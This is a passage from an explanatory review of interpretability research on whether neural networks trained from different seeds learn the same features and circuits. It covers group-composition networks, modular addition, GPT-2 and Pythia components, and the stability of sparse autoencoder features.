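| flip the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| flip the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss here too, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Different results from the interventions could have counted against the coset account, but the actual results do little to favor it over other accounts.

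### Which irreps a network learns

Dimension could not explain why networks learn the standard representation more often than standard-sign. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of neurons in a complete circuit, which needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the ρ-set.

| Irrep | Vectors in the smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|
| sign | 2 | 2 (a special case) |
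| standard | 5 | 25 |
| one five-dimensional irrep | 6 | 36 |
| standard-sign | 10 | 100 |
| the other five-dimensional irrep | 10 | 100 |
| 6d | 20 | 400 |

(Wu and colleagues list 12 vectors for the other five-dimensional irrep, but the subgroup they give for it has 12 elements, which makes the number of vectors 120 ÷ 12 = 10.)

This fits the broad pattern of the 2023 results. The two irreps that need the fewest neurons were the most common, and the 6d irrep, which would need over three times as many neurons as the network had, never appeared. The three irreps in the middle of the table fit less well, because they appeared at about the same rate although one needs roughly a third as many neurons as each of the others.

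One of the 2023 MLPs, a harder case, had 128 neurons and four key representations: sign, standard-sign, standard and 5d-a. Complete circuits for sign, standard and standard-sign would take 2 + 25 + 100 = 127 neurons, and either five-dimensional irrep would need at least 36 more, for a total of at least 163. Wu and colleagues do not make this calculation, but if their account applies to that network, at least one of its circuits was incomplete. This would not be unusual. Stander and colleagues often found subgroups that only one or two neurons in a network represented, and the 2023 threshold for a key representation was low enough to include small fragments of circuits.

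### Theories of why training selects these features

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied which weights would be best, whether or not training finds them. A network's margin is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, on the input where this gap is smallest. When the penalty on weights is very small, the best solution to the training problem approaches the largest margin possible for a fixed overall size of weights. They worked out what such solutions look like for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, trained on the full multiplication table.

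On S₅, every neuron in a maximum-margin network uses a single irrep, and the network uses all six non-trivial irreps, including the 6d one. For some other groups, it uses only a subset. If training always reached the maximum margin, networks trained from different seeds would use the same irreps, which is much closer to strong universality than what Chughtai and colleagues saw. However, the theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons for S₅, and the 2023 MLPs had 128. Some of the variation between seeds may have arisen because the networks were too small to hold every circuit. The theorem does not settle whether this happened, because the 2023 networks also used ReLUs and a different penalty on weights.

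Jianliang He, Leda Wang and colleagues studied training in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They proved that, for any finite group and almost any random start, each neuron settles on a single non-trivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The matrix that describes how the neuron uses the irrep also shrinks to rank one, which gives the form u · ρ(g)v that Wu and colleagues had observed. The theorem does not show that v lies in a ρ-set, so it does not explain the cosets.

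The proof assumes that the neurons square their input, that training uses the whole multiplication table, that the initial outputs are very small, and that the weights change only in direction at first and grow in overall scale later. It also replaces the training loss with an approximation that holds while the outputs are small.

For commutative groups, He, Wang and colleagues also proved that the irrep with the largest initial weight in each neuron comes to dominate the others, so the random initial weights determine which irrep the neuron learns. The proof further assumes that the input and output waves start in step and with matching sizes, and that no irrep except the trivial one is its own conjugate. In these groups, each irrep is equally likely to start with the largest weight, which is why the frequencies in such networks occur about equally often.

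In other groups, the irreps do not start out equal. In experiments on S₄, He, Wang and colleagues found that neurons favoured larger irreps. They had expected the opposite from the training objective, because small irreps can reach higher values of the quantity that training increases. But a larger irrep has more matrix entries, so it tends to receive more of a neuron's random initial weight, and training amplifies that initial advantage. They observed this but did not prove it.

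This seems to conflict with the S₅ results, where the largest irrep never appeared. Both results could hold if the lottery determines which irrep each neuron would learn by itself, but a large irrep rarely has enough neurons to be useful in a narrow network with ReLUs and weight decay. Neither paper tests this explanation.

He, Wang and colleagues list the mix of irreps in general groups as an open problem, along with grokking, which their proof can't address because it assumes training on every example. They also credit Tian (2025) with scaling laws for how features emerge in group arithmetic. In the survey *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) asks the same question about AI systems in general, namely which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

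### What this does to the 2023 verdict

Chughtai and colleagues judged that all 56 of their networks used one algorithm, and took this as support for weak universality. Later work suggests that they had the algorithm wrong, or at least incomplete. Even so, all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that used a single irrep and were constant on cosets, which supports weak universality at that level of description. The ρ-set circuit, a more exact description that also specifies how the neurons combine, fitted only about half of the S₅ networks.

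The other half of the networks are stronger or weaker evidence against weak universality depending on how they work. The ones in which u varied tended to have higher losses and larger weights, so Wu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in a poor version of the same solution. They speculate that the ones with missing pairs approximate the full sum with fewer terms. If both explanations are right, these networks contain imperfect copies of a shared circuit. If the networks combine their neurons in some other way, they share a kind of neuron but not an algorithm.

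## How universality is tested in other networks

Chughtai and colleagues advised checking many models and suggested starting with a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Wang and colleagues had worked out in 2022 how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", but they studied only that model. Chughtai and colleagues proposed searching for the circuit in the MultiBERTs, a set of similar language models trained from different seeds. If some of those models lacked it, the next step would be to find out how many other mechanisms do the same job.

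GPT-2 predicts the next word from the words before it, while BERT models fill in blanks using the words on both sides. If the circuit were missing from every MultiBERT, this difference might be the cause rather than the seed. Only comparing the MultiBERTs with each other would isolate the effect of the seed.

### What a test has to specify

Researchers first have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways circuits in two models can correspond. They can do the same job, sit at similar depths, form at similar points in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations. Two circuits can match in some of these ways but not others. For example, many language models have induction heads, which help them continue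 a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, but Chughtai and colleagues note that different circuits sometimes produce these heads.

The result also depends on which models are compared. Copies of one model trained from different random seeds may learn the same features and circuits even when models with different architectures do not.

Finally, a test needs a measure of how well two things match and an estimate of how well they would match by chance. Suppose we draw two sets of 4,096 random directions in a space of 512 dimensions. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and close to 0 for a typical random pair. But each direction's best match in the other set has an average similarity of about 0.16, because there are 4,096 candidates to choose from.

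### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is the closest test to the 2023 experiment, since it is group composition on a cyclic group. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported that transformers learn two algorithms for it. The algorithm a network learned depended on its attention layer, which moves information between input positions. Networks that could learn how much to attend to each input used the "Clock", and networks with fixed, uniform attention used the "Pizza".

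Both algorithms place the inputs a and b on a circle. The Clock then adds their angles, like the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described. The Pizza adds the two points as vectors, which requires no multiplication. We can see the difference on a 12-hour clock face. All the pairs below add up to 6 modulo 12, so the Clock would send each to 6 o'clock.

| Inputs | Direction of the vector sum | Length of the vector sum |
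|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 3 o'clock | 1.73 |
| 1 and 5 | 3 o'clock | 1 |
| 8 and 10 | 9 o'clock | 1.73 |
| 12 and 6 | none | 0 |

In the Pizza algorithm, pairs with the same answer lie on a line through the centre, and a later non-linear step must give both ends the same answer. The vector sum shrinks as the inputs move apart and is zero when they are opposite, so the network needs other frequencies for those cases. These results seemed to count against even weak universality, because networks trained on the same data appeared to share neither circuits nor an algorithm.

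*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two kinds of transformer are nearly the same. It compares four designs on addition modulo 59: the two transformers, an MLP that adds the embeddings of a and b, and an MLP that places them side by side. The appendices give 703 as the number of networks of each design, but the main text gives it as the total.

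The argument starts from earlier work by McCracken and colleagues, which found that the input to a first-layer neuron is approximately cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ). Here θₐ and θ_b are the angles of a and b on the circle, and φ and ψ are fixed shifts for that neuron. If φ and ψ are equal, the expression becomes

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

The two brackets are the coordinates of the Pizza's vector sum, so a group of such neurons contains only the Pizza's disc. If the shifts differ, the group contains cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b separately, and these four numbers trace a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A Clock needs products such as cos θₐ cos θ_b, which a sum of separate waves in a and b can't produce.

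A neuron with equal shifts responds most strongly when a = b, so the researchers recorded where each neuron peaked. In both kinds of transformer, the peaks clustered around a = b. The researchers also measured how much the distribution of peaks differed between designs, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.02 to 0.03 between the two transformers, and 0.17 to 0.21 between the transformers and the side-by-side MLP.

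Two further checks supported this. In one trained network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance in a group of first-layer neurons, as they would for a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted the holes in the shapes formed by the activations, which distinguishes a disc from a circle or a torus. They did this for networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds for each. Both kinds of transformer mostly had discs in the first layer, and discs or circles in later layers.

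This is good evidence that networks with learned attention are not pure Clocks. The evidence that the two transformers are equivalent is weaker. Zhong and colleagues had distinguished them partly by whether small changes to the two inputs' embeddings affect the scores in the same way. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated that measurement, the two transformers differed from each other by 0.775, while each differed from the side-by-side MLP by 1.24 to 1.35. They also found that some neurons in the networks with learned attention contain a wave in a + b, as in a Clock, so those networks may be mostly Pizza with some Clock mixed in.

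Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count the side-by-side MLP as the same solution, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs flattens it into the disc. This is a broader definition of sameness, so the claim is weaker.

The earlier paper by McCracken and colleagues describes the shared solution even more abstractly, as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7 are enough to identify any number below 105. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows down the answer, and the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. On this account, networks with different frequencies still run the same algorithm. The two papers share several authors, so they are not independent.

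Other work extends the 2023 algorithm to new tasks without testing how it varies between seeds. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers to multiply modulo 165. Numbers that share a factor with 165 have no inverse, so GCR cannot score them as possible answers. However, they fall into classes that are themselves groups. For example, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a group modulo 15, with 6 as the identity.

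Chen and colleagues propose that the network first finds the right class and then applies GCR inside it. Characters of these smaller groups explained between 71% and 99% of the variance in the logits, depending on the class. The main analysis uses a single seed, so it provides little evidence of how consistently networks learn this method. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational, and the coset dispute showed that logits can correlate with characters even when the network doesn't multiply matrices.

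### Neurons and attention heads in language models

Researchers have no complete list of the features a language model might learn, so they usually compare the models' components directly. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They correlated the activity of every neuron in one model with that of every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). To allow for chance, they subtracted the best correlations that remained after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer. Only 1–5% of neurons had consistent counterparts, though most of those had a clear interpretation.

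One-to-one matching can miss features that are spread over several neurons, as with the image networks that Li and colleagues compared, so the models may have had more than 1–5% of their features in common.

Trott studied a simpler component, attention heads that focus on the previous token. The study covered four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI released for research, with nine seeds of each size and 16 checkpoints from each training run. The heads emerged at about the same time in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps (two billion tokens). Across training, the strength of this attention had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

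It was much harder to predict where the heads would form than when. In the smallest model, for instance, they appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott identified the heads by what they attend to and did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions, so the agreement may not extend to the circuits the heads belong to.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Many researchers now look for features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of directions. Each direction is a candidate feature, and the autoencoder uses only a few at a time.

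The autoencoder's own random seed complicates the test, because it also affects which features the autoencoder finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained several autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues report that common features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot.

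Two autoencoders trained on different models might share only 30% of their features even if the models learned the same ones, because two autoencoders trained on the same model might overlap just as little. To check whether the models differ, researchers can train several autoencoders on each model and test whether features vary more between models than within one.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, avoided part of this problem by applying a single autoencoder to different models. McCann trained it on one seed of Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million weights, and then tested it on the activations of eight other seeds, where it failed badly. McCann then found the rotation that best aligned each model's activations with those of the first, and tested the autoencoder again on the rotated activations. The ranges below cover different points in the network.

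| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activity in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0–8% | 15–51% |

(A negative share means that the autoencoder did worse than always guessing the average.)

McCann concludes that models trained from different seeds learn the same features in rotated coordinates. It makes sense to allow rotations because the activations come from the residual stream, the channel through which a transformer's layers pass information to each other. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation in the residual stream favours particular axes, so rotating the axes leaves the computation unchanged. This is not true of neurons inside an MLP layer, where the non-linearity acts on each neuron separately.

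But allowing rotations also makes a match easier to find. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, and it can line up the directions in which two sets of activations vary most even if the individual features differ. Good reconstruction is weak evidence too. In McCann's baseline, which used a much smaller transformer that tracks nested brackets, the autoencoder reconstructed 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The correlations of individual features are better evidence, and they remained modest after the rotation.

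Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rotation account. McCann trained separate autoencoders on the different seeds and compared their dictionaries without rotation. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches had an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' coordinates differed by a random rotation, that average should have been about 0.16, as in the earlier example. The similarity may be high because the autoencoders started from the same initial weights and their dictionaries changed little during training, a possibility McCann does not discuss. Repeating the comparison with different initial weights would test this.

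The bracket-tracking networks also gave some evidence about circuits. McCann lined up the weights of four networks with those of a fifth as closely as possible, then measured how much removing each component hurt performance. The effects in the fifth network correlated with those in the others at only 0.52 to 0.69, although the networks gave almost identical outputs. The networks may therefore depend on their components to different degrees, even if their features match after a rotation.

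### How far the practice has spread

Researchers now test universality across seeds in small networks and in a few open language models, but not yet routinely. Trott argues that interpretability still lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model should apply to another. Barez and colleagues recommend that studies using sparse autoencoders report how stable their features are across seeds. They note that few comparisons of autoencoder designs have rigorously accounted for this variation.

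The meanings of weak and strong universality have also changed since the 2023 paper. There, strong universality meant that models learn the same specific features and circuits, while weak universality meant only that the same principles underlie them. Barez and colleagues use weak universality to mean that models converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even if they represent them differently. They use strong universality to mean that the internal representations also converge on a common form.

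The same finding can therefore be classified differently under the two sets of definitions. Barez and colleagues cite features and circuits that recur across models as support for weak universality, but under the 2023 definitions these would support the strong form if the same ones appeared in every model. Barez and colleagues' claim that weak universality has more support thus differs from the 2023 conclusion. Their definition of the strong form also doesn't specify whether two representations that match only after a rotation count as the same, and the classification of McCann's result depends on this.

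Checking many seeds is expensive, and developers are unlikely to train a frontier model dozens of times just to see whether its circuits recur. Trott acknowledges that most models come with neither alternative seeds nor training checkpoints, but replies that researchers can still use open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2. They can also check whether agreement increases with size. Larger Pythia models developed more similarly to one another in Trott's study, but the largest had only 410 million weights, and McCann did not test models with more than 10 billion.

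Some checks are practical even for a frontier model. Researchers can retrain an autoencoder with a new seed, which takes far less compute than retraining the model and shows which features depend on the autoencoder. They can also test an explanation directly in the model being studied, for instance by removing a feature and seeing whether the behaviour it is supposed to cause disappears. This may be enough for auditing one particular model, since the explanation doesn't have to hold in any other. The developer would need to repeat the test when a new model replaces that one.
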